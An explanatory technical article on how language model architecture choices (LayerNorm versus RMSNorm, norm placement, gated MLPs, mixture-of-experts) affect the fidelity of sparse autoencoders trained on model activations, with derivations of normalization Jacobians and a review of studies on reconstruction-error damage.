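# How a language model's architecture affects the fidelity of autoencoders trained on its activations: normalization, gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts

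## Activation autoencoders, fidelity scores and the architectures compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each internal activation of a language model as a combination of a few learned directions. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The learned directions often stand for something a person could name, which the individual numbers rarely do. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, contains a direction tied to Chinese text, and suppressing it stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to inspect models and sometimes to steer them.

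Replacing the original activation with the rewritten one usually makes the language model predict text a little worse. The size of this loss varies between language models, which also differ in how they normalize their activations, how their feedforward blocks are built, and whether every token passes through the same weights. If the loss followed from those choices, a team could use a new model's configuration file to estimate how well an SAE would work on it before training one. Training SAEs can take a lot of compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for *Gemma Scope*, a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

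### Where the activations come from

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

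Researchers usually train SAEs at one of three sites: the residual stream between layers, the output of an attention block, or the output of a feedforward block. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues cover all three at every layer of the 2B and 9B models. They read the attention heads before the block's last linear map and normalization, but read the feedforward output after its normalization. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) worked only on the residual stream, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way up models of the GPT-4 family.

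### The autoencoder

Call the language model under study the subject model and one of its activations $x$. An SAE with $M$ features computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives each of the $M$ features a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one learned direction per feature, weighted by the nonzero scores. $M$ is normally much larger than $d$, and the ratio $M/d$ is called the expansion factor, or relative dictionary width. For example, an SAE with 32K features on a model of width 2,048 has an expansion factor of 16.

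SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, the scores (3.1, 0.2, 1.7, −0.4, 0.9) become (3.1, 0, 1.7, 0, 0). Because $k$ fixes the sparsity in advance, training only has to minimize the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. The JumpReLU design of *Gemma Scope* instead learns a threshold for each feature and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ on the number of active features. Its sparsity results from training, and the experimenter can adjust it only indirectly, through $\lambda$. Subject models are therefore much easier to compare with TopK.

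An autoencoder may have fewer active features than its nominal width $M$, because some features may stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in this sense when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE.

### Four scores

The first score measures sparsity, and the other three measure fidelity.

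L0 is the average number of features active per token. An SAE that activates 40, 55 and 70 features on three tokens has an L0 of 55. For a TopK SAE, L0 is $k$.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

If two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (−1, 1), their mean is (1, 1), and their squared distances from it add up to 4 + 4 = 8. If the SAE returns (2, 1) and (−1, 2), its squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and the FVU is 2/8 = 0.25.

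Loss increase measures how much the subject model's cross-entropy rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token. If it is 2.40 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on some text with the original activation and 2.52 nats with the reconstruction, the loss increase is 0.12 nats. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 11%.

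Loss recovered puts the same rise on a percentage scale by comparing it with the damage from removing the activation altogether. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{CE_{\text{SAE}}-CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{ablated}}-CE_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here "ablated" means that a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an algebraically identical version of this score.

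### What the baseline does to loss recovered

The denominator of that formula needs scrutiny because it depends on what is ablated and how. To continue the example with invented numbers, zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far, and the loss might jump to 10.40. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.12/8.00, or 98.5%. Replacing the activations with their mean is gentler if the mean carries something that later layers rely on, and the loss might reach only 6.40. The same SAE then scores 97%. If the SAE instead sits on a single feedforward block whose removal raises the loss by just 0.20 nats, the same rise of 0.12 nats gives a score of 40%.

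A score measured against zero ablation can make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% by this measure, yet the resulting loss was what one would expect from a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Lieberum and colleagues note that mean-ablating the residual stream does far more harm than mean-ablating one layer. In their results, FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but the loss increase was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that small errors matter more there because everything computed earlier has to pass through it.

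Loss recovered is especially misleading when comparing architectures. Zeroing an activation raises the loss more in some models than in others, so two SAEs that increase the loss by the same amount could have different loss recovered scores. The loss increase itself doesn't depend on this baseline. It is still an imperfect measure for comparing models, since 0.12 nats may represent much more training compute in a strong model than in a weak one.

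### Why squared error does not travel between models

Raw squared error grows with the width of the model and with the square of its activations' scale. If one model has width 768 and a variance of 1 per coordinate, and another has width 4,096 and a variance of 25 per coordinate, their total variances are 768 and 102,400. An SAE that misses a tenth of the variance will have an error of 76.8 on the first model and 10,240 on the second. The second error is about 133 times the first only because the activations differ in width and scale. Differences this large are realistic. Lieberum and colleagues write that activation norms can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between the layers and sites of their models, and they rescale each set of activations to a mean squared norm of 1 before training.

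FVU removes both effects by dividing the error by variance rather than squared length. When the mean activation is long, squared length is much larger than variance, so dividing by it makes the error look smaller. However, one direction with enormous variance can dominate FVU's denominator. Some comparisons therefore also report the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1 share) and the FVU that remains once that component is removed (content FVU).

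Fidelity scores also depend on which tokens are included and how activations are scaled. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used test suite, and *Gemma Scope* both leave out the special tokens that begin, end and pad a text. Qwen-Scope drops activations with extremely large norms, which in two of its models appear most often at the first token. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to unit length before passing it to the SAE. FVUs computed under different conventions are hard to compare, especially for models in which a handful of tokens carry most of the variance.

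### Holding sparsity and width equal

Any SAE reconstructs well if it can activate enough features. *SAEBench* includes principal component analysis as a baseline autoencoder, which reconstructs perfectly with an L0 about equal to the model's width. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature. It could also reconstruct perfectly, by storing a separate direction for every activation, but its features would be uninformative.

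How much do these two settings matter at ordinary values? For SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ features and $k$ active, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error (their counterpart of FVU) as

$$L(n,k)=\exp(-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln k).$$

The second term does not shrink however wide the SAE becomes. With $n=131{,}072$ and $k=32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers the error to 0.34, and making the SAE eight times wider at $k=32$ lowers it to 0.36. So a difference of 0.06 or 0.08 between two subject models is not evidence about architecture unless their SAEs have the same L0 and width.

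Comparisons between architectures also have to account for model size. At fixed $k$, Gao and colleagues needed more features to reach the same error on larger models of the GPT-4 family, and the error fell more slowly as they added features.

Researchers can measure an SAE's fidelity more consistently than its interpretability, though low error is not the only goal of training one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored 28 checkpoints of each with the quality metrics in *SAEBench*, such as how well single features pick out a concept. None separated the four SAEs as clearly or as stably as mean squared error did, and scores on two of the metrics got worse as training went on. Noise in these metrics would probably hide a small effect of the subject model's architecture.

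### The architectural components

Normalization rescales a vector before or after a block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j(x_j-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}}\odot g+b,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\varepsilon}}\odot g.$$

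The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (typically $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$) that prevents division by zero. With gain 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.45, 1.34). Apart from the effect of the gain, RMSNorm keeps the vector's direction, which LayerNorm generally does not.

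Placement is a separate choice. Writing $B$ for an attention or feedforward block, the two arrangements that matter here are

$$\text{pre-norm: } x\leftarrow x+B(\text{Norm}(x)),\qquad \text{sandwich norm: } x\leftarrow x+\text{Norm}_2\big(B(\text{Norm}_1(x))\big).$$

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition. Most designers have since switched to pre-norm because it trains more stably, as the first *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) notes. Under pre-norm, nothing rescales the stream between layers, so its length can grow from layer to layer. Sandwich norm adds some control over how much each block contributes. Several recent models also apply QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys inside attention but not the residual stream.

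A plain MLP computes $W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(W_{\text{up}}x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as GELU. A gated MLP multiplies two projections together:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

In SwiGLU, $\phi$ is SiLU, $\phi(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. If a hidden unit's gate input is −5, the gate multiplies the unit's second projection by about −0.03, so the unit contributes almost nothing, whatever the value of that projection. GeGLU uses GELU instead of SiLU.

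A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router. The router is a linear map that scores every expert for the token at hand, and the block's output is a weighted sum over the best-scoring few:

$$\text{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{TopK}(r(x))}p_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Implementations compute the weights $p_i$ differently. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that applies the softmax to all 64 experts, so the weights of the 8 selected experts sum to less than 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models apply it only to the selected experts, so their weights sum to 1 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Some designs, such as the Qwen3-Next model that *SlimQwen* (2026) starts from, add shared experts that process every token. Choosing 8 experts out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion combinations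 in each layer.

A model with tied embeddings uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while an untied model uses two. This choice affects the vectors that enter the residual stream. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, surveyed 291 open model repositories and found usable tokens with near-zero input embeddings in 67 of the 190 untied models and none of the 101 tied ones. This happens to tokens that never occur in the training text, because weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, shrinks their input rows. Tying prevents this because the same row is also used to score outputs.

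Position encoding, the last column in the table below, also affects the residual stream. Models with learned absolute positions add a position-specific vector to each token embedding before the first layer. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates queries and keys inside attention and adds nothing to the stream directly.

| Model family | Normalization and placement | MLP | Experts (active) | Embeddings | Positions |
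|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm, pre-norm | plain, GELU | none | tied | learned absolute |
| Pythia | LayerNorm, pre-norm; attention and MLP run in parallel | plain, GELU | none | untied | RoPE on a quarter of each head |
| Llama 3.1 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | gated, SwiGLU | none | untied | RoPE |
| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm, sandwich norm | gated, GeGLU | none | tied | RoPE |
| Qwen2.5 (dense) | RMSNorm, pre-norm | gated, SwiGLU | none | tied up to 3B, untied from 7B | RoPE |
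| Qwen3 (dense) | RMSNorm, pre-norm, QK-norm | gated, SwiGLU | none | tied up to 4B, untied from 8B | RoPE |
| Qwen3 (MoE) | RMSNorm, pre-norm, QK-norm | gated, SwiGLU | 128 (8) | untied | RoPE |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | RMSNorm, pre-norm, QK-norm | gated, SwiGLU | 64 (8) | untied | RoPE |
| gpt-oss | RMSNorm, pre-norm | gated, SwiGLU variant | 128 or 32 (4) | untied | RoPE with YaRN |

The Qwen3 rows follow the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), except for tying in the MoE models, and the OLMoE row follows Muennighoff and colleagues. The gpt-oss embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, since OpenAI lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two together and a single matrix for 201,088 tokens at width 2,880 has 0.58 billion. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia entries reflect how practitioners generally describe these models, as do the MLP type and positions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and the tying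 of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 MoE models. Anyone relying on one of these entries for a particular checkpoint should confirm it in the configuration file.

### The question

The question is whether two subject models' rows in the table predict which model's SAE will have the lower FVU and the smaller loss increase, and by roughly how much. For this comparison, both SAEs are trained with the same recipe, at the same site and a comparable depth, with equal L0 and an equal expansion factor. The prediction has to be more accurate than one based on model size alone. It also has to account for architectural choices that occur together, since the two LayerNorm families in the table are also the only two with plain MLPs.

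Few published SAEs meet even the first set of conditions. Qwen-Scope comes close, with one pipeline for dense and MoE models and two subject models of width 2,048, the dense Qwen3-1.7B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen Team released SAEs with L0 of 50 and 100 for both models. The SAEs with L0 of 50 match, with an expansion factor of 16 for each model, but those with L0 of 100 have a factor of 16 for the dense model and 64 for the MoE model. "Equal L0" is also ambiguous when widths differ, because 50 active features are 2.4% of the number of dimensions in a model of width 2,048 but 1% in Qwen3.5-27B, which has a width of 5,120.

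## Derivation: how normalization passes on or shrinks reconstruction error

An SAE's error $e=\hat{x}-x$ can change the subject model's predictions only through the layers above the SAE. Every model in the table normalizes the input to each block in those layers, and normalizes again just before the final scores. The error that reaches a block therefore depends on the normalization's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output.

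### RMSNorm

Write $r=\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$ for the root mean square of $x$, leaving out the small constant $\varepsilon$. Coordinate $i$ of the output is $y_i=g_ix_i/r$. A change in $x_j$ affects $y_i$ directly when $i=j$, and it always affects $y_i$ through $r$, since $\partial r/\partial x_j=x_j/(dr)$. With $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=g_i\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}}{r}-\frac{x_i}{r^2}\cdot\frac{x_j}{dr}\right)=\frac{g_i}{r}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{x_ix_j}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right),$$

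or, as a matrix,

$$J_{\text{RMS}}(x)=\text{diag}(g)\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) uses the same convention. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) omits $\sqrt d$ from the definition of RMSNorm, so its Jacobian is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

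The error has two parts, one parallel to $x$ and one perpendicular to it. The bracket removes the parallel part. The fraction in front divides the perpendicular part by the length of $x$, up to the constant $\sqrt d$, and the gains then rescale each coordinate. So, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out, if an earlier step has made $x$ ten times longer, the next normalization makes the perturbation entering the following block ten times smaller.

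RMSNorm gives the same output for $cx$ as for $x$, for any positive $c$. An error exactly along $x$ only rescales $x$, so it doesn't change the output unless it is large enough to reverse the vector. Cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ ignores such errors too. If $x$ and the error $e$ both become $c$ times larger, the Jacobian becomes $c$ times smaller and the output moves exactly as far as before. For a given error direction, the change in output therefore depends on the length of the error relative to the length of $x$, and is unaffected by the differences in activation scale that make raw squared errors incomparable between models.

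### LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then does what RMSNorm does. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, a study of rounding errors in transformers, split it in this way. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by $P=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. With $x_c=Px$ for the centred vector, the chain rule gives

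$$J_{\text{LN}}(x)=\text{diag}(g)\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x_c\rVert}\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}-\frac{x_cx_c^\top}{\lVert x_c\rVert^2}\right).$$

The learned bias is a constant, so it drops out. *KiteNorm* (2026) gives the same matrix and proves that the bracket is an orthogonal projection. The projection removes two orthogonal directions, $\mathbf 1$ and $x_c$, and leaves any component orthogonal to both unchanged. LayerNorm's output therefore doesn't change when $x$ is rescaled or when every coordinate increases by the same amount.

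When $\varepsilon$ is included, normalization removes nearly all of an error along $x_c$, but not all of it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the remaining fraction as $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinates. For $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, that is about one part in 100,000.

LayerNorm deletes one more direction than RMSNorm, $\mathbf 1$, and in a model of width 4,096 a random error has on average only 0.02% of its squared length along it. An experiment in *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) suggests that the deleted directions matter little compared with the division by length. Everett used untrained networks of width 256 that apply RMSNorm after each residual addition, and measured the effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian, which is roughly the number of directions in which a change at the input still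 changes the output. The deleted direction accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the full rank, and the rescaling accounted for almost all the rest of the loss. The choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm should therefore have almost no direct effect on how much of an SAE's error gets through, though it could have an indirect effect if it leads a model to learn differently shaped activations.

### A worked example

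If $d=3$, the gains are all 1, $x=(0,3,4)$ and the error is $e=(0,1,0)$, then $x$ has length 5. The part of $e$ along $x$ has length $3/5=0.6$, and the part perpendicular to $x$ has length 0.8. RMSNorm multiplies the perpendicular part by $\sqrt3/5\approx0.346$, so the normalized vector moves by about 0.28.

If the first coordinate is changed to 100, the length of $x$ rises to about 100.1, and almost all of $e$ is perpendicular to $x$. The multiplier falls to $\sqrt3/100.1\approx0.0173$, so the same error moves the normalized vector by only about 0.017.

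The table compares these first-order shifts with exact ones, which come from normalizing $x$ and $x+e$ separately.

| Activation | RMSNorm, first order | RMSNorm, exact | LayerNorm, first order | LayerNorm, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 4) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| (100, 3, 4) | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The approximation is about 10% off in the first row, where the error is a fifth as long as the activation, and nearly exact in the second. LayerNorm differs visibly from RMSNorm here because $\mathbf 1$ is one of only three directions.

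### Equal FVU, unequal cost

Suppose these two activations are the whole dataset. Their mean is (50, 3, 4), and their squared distances from the mean sum to 5,000. Three SAEs each make a single error of length 1. The first is off by (0, 1, 0) on the short activation, the second by (0, 1, 0) on the long one, and the third by (0, 0.6, 0.8) on the short one. All three have an FVU of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. To first order, their errors move the normalized vector by 0.28, 0.017 and 0, respectively.

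FVU sums squared errors over all tokens and divides the total by a single number for the whole dataset. The Jacobian removes the part of each token's error that is parallel to that token's activation, then divides the rest by the activation's length. Two SAEs with equal FVU can therefore increase the loss by different amounts, because their errors point in different directions or fall on different tokens. Real models contain directions as dominant as the 100 in this example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

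Normalization can make an error on a long activation small in absolute terms while leaving it large relative to the coordinate it affects. RMSNorm turns (0, 3, 4) into (0, 1.04, 1.39) and (100, 3, 4) into (1.73, 0.052, 0.069). Because of the 100, it shrinks the 3 and the 4 much more in the second vector, along with any error in them. Budzinskiy and colleagues proved that, to first order, RMSNorm at most doubles the largest relative error among the coordinates. If the 100 is exact, their formula gives a factor of 1.0007 for the other two coordinates. A relative error of a third in the second coordinate (4 instead of 3) is therefore still about a third after normalization.

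The gains and weights that follow normalization are the same for every token, and they can cancel the benefit of the smaller absolute shift. If every token has the large coordinate, training can raise the gains on the other coordinates enough to restore their size, which also restores the size of the error. If only a few tokens have it, the gains and weights have to suit the ordinary tokens, so an error on one of those few tokens reaches the next block at a fraction of its usual size.

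A rough formula for the first case uses the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. This ratio is called outlier severity, $\gamma$. If all activations are equally long and the errors lie across them, the mean squared shift of the normalized vector, divided by its squared length, is

$$\frac{\text{FVU}}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

At an FVU of 0.2, this is 0.2 for $\gamma=0$ and 0.04 for $\gamma=2$. But all tokens share the mean, so training can compensate for a long one, and the fivefold advantage may disappear. FVU is then the better guide to how much the error harms the language model's predictions. When the length comes from a few tokens with very long activations, FVU is a poor guide, because these tokens supply most of its denominator while errors on the other tokens may do most of the harm.

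### Pre-norm and the skip path

A normalization on the way into a block does not act on the residual stream itself. Writing $J_B$ for the Jacobian of an attention or feedforward block, an error $e$ in the stream becomes, after one more block,

$$\text{pre-norm: } (I+J_BJ_{\text{Norm}})\,e,\qquad \text{post-norm: } J_{\text{Norm}}(I+J_B)\,e.$$

Everett writes the two placements in this form. Under post-norm, the whole error passes through a normalization after every block. Under pre-norm, the identity matrix carries a full copy of the error forward, and the stream itself is normalized only at the end, before the model computes its scores. The blocks read normalized copies of the stream and add their outputs to it.

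An error along $x$ can therefore affect later blocks. Suppose $x=(0,3,4)$ and the SAE returns a vector 10% too short, so that $e=(0,-0.3,-0.4)$. The next block's normalization removes this error. If attention receives correct vectors from the other tokens, the block computes the same output as it would without the error, say $(5,0,0)$. Adding this output makes the correct stream $(5,3,4)$ but leaves $e$ unchanged. Half of the squared length of $e$ is now perpendicular to the stream, and the next normalization passes that half on. So if an SAE on the residual stream gets the length wrong, the old contents of the stream have the wrong weight relative to everything later blocks write.

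As the stream grows, an SAE error that stays unchanged on the skip path becomes smaller relative to it. Everett found that in untrained pre-norm networks, each block adds an output of roughly constant length and nearly at right angles to the stream, so the stream's length grows in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks. If an error enters after block 8 of 32 and stays on the skip path, its length relative to the stream would then halve by the end, since $\sqrt{8/32}=0.5$. Post-norm resets the stream to a fixed length after every block, so it gives no such reduction.

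Even under pre-norm, the skip path carries only part of the error. In Everett's random networks with 384 blocks, the contributions that pass through exactly one block totaled 2.4 times the size of the skip contribution under pre-norm and 14 times under post-norm. These networks were untrained and had no attention, only feedforward blocks, so the figures are better evidence for the ordering of the two placements than for the exact ratios. Everett notes that earlier work on trained pre-norm language models found that the Jacobians of deep blocks approach the identity, which would make the skip path more important late in the model.

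The same reasoning explains why a given relative error does less harm in a block's output than in the stream. Suppose a feedforward block under pre-norm writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 50. If an SAE on the block's output leaves an error 30% as long as that output, the error has length 1.5, or 3% of the stream's length. A 30% error from an SAE on the stream would have length 15. Lieberum and colleagues explain in the same way why their residual-stream SAEs increase loss more.

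### Sandwich norm and where the SAE reads

Sandwich norm leaves the identity path alone too. An error already in the stream becomes

$$(I+J_{\text{Norm}_2}\,J_B\,J_{\text{Norm}_1})\,e,$$

so the skip path carries it on exactly as under pre-norm. The new element is $\text{Norm}_2$, between a block's raw output $u$ and the stream. For an SAE on block outputs it matters a great deal whether the SAE reads before or after $\text{Norm}_2$.

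If the SAE reconstructs the raw output $u$, its error enters the stream as $J_{\text{Norm}_2}(u)\,e$. The normalization removes any error in the length of $u$ and rescales the rest by $\sqrt d/\lVert u\rVert$. With $d=3$, unit gains and an error of length 1 perpendicular to $u$, the stream receives an error of length 0.35 if $u$ has length 5 and 0.035 if $u$ has length 50. Under plain pre-norm, the error would have length 1 in both cases. If the SAE instead reconstructs the output of $\text{Norm}_2$, its error enters the stream unchanged, including any error in length.

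The rescaling can also enlarge errors. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes a normalization between the feedforward output and the residual stream in OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. It reports that in certain layers of OLMo-2, the beginning-of-text token has an unusually small root mean square at the input of this normalization. In the three-dimensional example, normalizing a raw output of length 0.05 would multiply an error perpendicular to it by about 35. Training an SAE to minimize squared error on raw outputs does little to improve its reconstruction of such a token, because even a large relative error on the token adds almost nothing to the total.

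In *Gemma Scope*, reconstruction errors from the feedforward SAEs go straight into the residual stream, while errors from the attention SAEs first pass through a linear map and a normalization. Equal FVU at the two sites therefore does not imply equal error in the residual stream.

A comparison between Gemma 2 and a pre-norm model such as Llama 3.1 has a similar problem. With unit gains, every normalized output has length $\sqrt d$. A feedforward SAE on Gemma 2 therefore reconstructs vectors that $\text{Norm}_2$ has brought to roughly equal length, whereas one on Llama 3.1 reconstructs outputs whose lengths may vary widely from token to token. FVU could differ between the two for this reason alone. Training the Gemma 2 SAE on activations from before $\text{Norm}_2$ would make the two models' activations more alike, but its errors would then pass through $\text{Norm}_2$ before reaching the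 stream, while those on Llama 3.1 would be added directly. Comparisons of the two designs at this site should report the loss increase along with FVU.

### SAE errors against random errors

The derivation so far assumes that only normalization determines how much an error affects the model's output. Results from GPT-2 small, a pre-norm model with LayerNorm, can test this assumption. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced the model's residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions on 2 million tokens. As a baseline, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the SAE reconstruction was. He measured the damage mainly by the KL divergence between the model's full next-token distributions before and after the replacement.

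The SAE errors raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upward, so the difference was not due to a few extreme tokens. Gurnee also replaced the activation at only a single token, because SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might resemble one another and add up, unlike independent random errors. The SAE error still did more than twice as much damage as the random error at that token and, apart from one layer, at the following token.

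The normalization's Jacobian cannot account for this gap. GPT-2 small has width 768, so LayerNorm removes about 2/768, or 0.3%, of a random error's squared length. An SAE error of the same length could therefore keep at most about 0.3% more. With unit gains, the two errors should move the next block's input about equally far, and the SAE error should move it less if part of that error lies along $x$. The extra damage must come from how the learned gains and the weights applied to the normalized vector act on the error's direction.

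Another of Gurnee's findings does fit the derivation. SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of their feature activations tend to return vectors that are too short, and Gurnee found that this shortening did not cause the gap on the residual stream, as expected if the next normalization removes errors in length. He also tested SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, which GPT-2 does not normalize before adding them to the stream. For these SAEs, the ratio to random errors was smaller, 0.9 to 1.7, but changes in length accounted for more of the difference.

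A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that direction matters so much because later layers read the stream along particular feature directions and filter out small readings as interference. A random error would spread thinly over all of these directions and be filtered out, while an SAE error would concentrate on a few. Someone objected that SAE errors should then always do far more damage than random ones. In a test with 500 random errors per token, many SAE errors did about as much damage as the average random error, and others did far more.

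Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. They reproduced his result with those errors, then drew new ones along the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. These new errors generally did about as much damage as SAE errors. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

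So SAE errors do about as much harm as other errors that resemble real differences between activations. Isotropic noise does unusually little, because most of it falls in directions the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim's tests of end-to-end SAEs also show how much direction matters. These SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions and, in one variant, the activations of later layers too. Their errors are generally long but cause little KL divergence. Lengthening the errors had little effect until they reached a length of about 50, where the KL divergence rose sharply. The mean distance between two real activations at that site was about 82.

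### Absorption in later layers

The first-order picture also implies that an error twice as large changes later activations twice as much, since a product of Jacobians multiplies every error by a factor that does not depend on its size. Measurements in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contradict this. The paper studies how later layers respond to errors caused by pruning, the removal of weights from a trained model. Jing, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one layer's output and tracked the relative drift, which is the length of the difference between disturbed and undisturbed activations divided by the length of the undisturbed ones.

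They set the noise to 1% of the activations' length, about the size of the error from pruning a layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, noise added in early layers grew in relative terms as it passed through later layers, while noise added in middle and late layers shrank. With 0.01% noise, the relative drift grew with depth wherever they added it, including at layers where the 1% noise had shrunk.

The stream gets longer with depth, so an error that stays the same length on the skip path becomes smaller relative to it. This could account for part of the shrinking. Adding a fixed error to a longer vector also turns it less, so the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed activations would fall even without any correction. Jing and colleagues report such a fall and take it as a sign of active correction. However, the growth of the stream cannot explain why the result reverses between the two noise levels,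 because the undisturbed stream is the same in both cases.

Jing and colleagues attribute the reversal to the network's nonlinear parts: normalization, the softmax in attention, and the activation functions. Normalization alone is an unlikely source. For an error across $x$ that is 1% as long as $x$, the Jacobian gives the shift of the normalized vector correctly to within 0.004%. There are two reasons for caution about the measurements themselves:

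- Jing and colleagues scale the noise to the length of the activations of a whole batch taken together. If a few tokens have very long activations, noise of 1% overall is a much larger disturbance for all the others.
- They ran their models in 16-bit floating point, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%. If this holds for the noise tests too, rounding may have contributed to the drift at the 0.01% level. They argue that the smooth transition between the two regimes rules out numerical artifacts, but a constant amount of rounding error would also give a smooth transition.

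The differences between layers seem to be real. Jing and colleagues used these differences to shift pruning away from layers whose errors grow and toward layers whose errors shrink. In one test on LLaMA-2-7B with 70% of the weights removed, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 30.55 to 23.19, while random shifts raised it to 36.72 on average.

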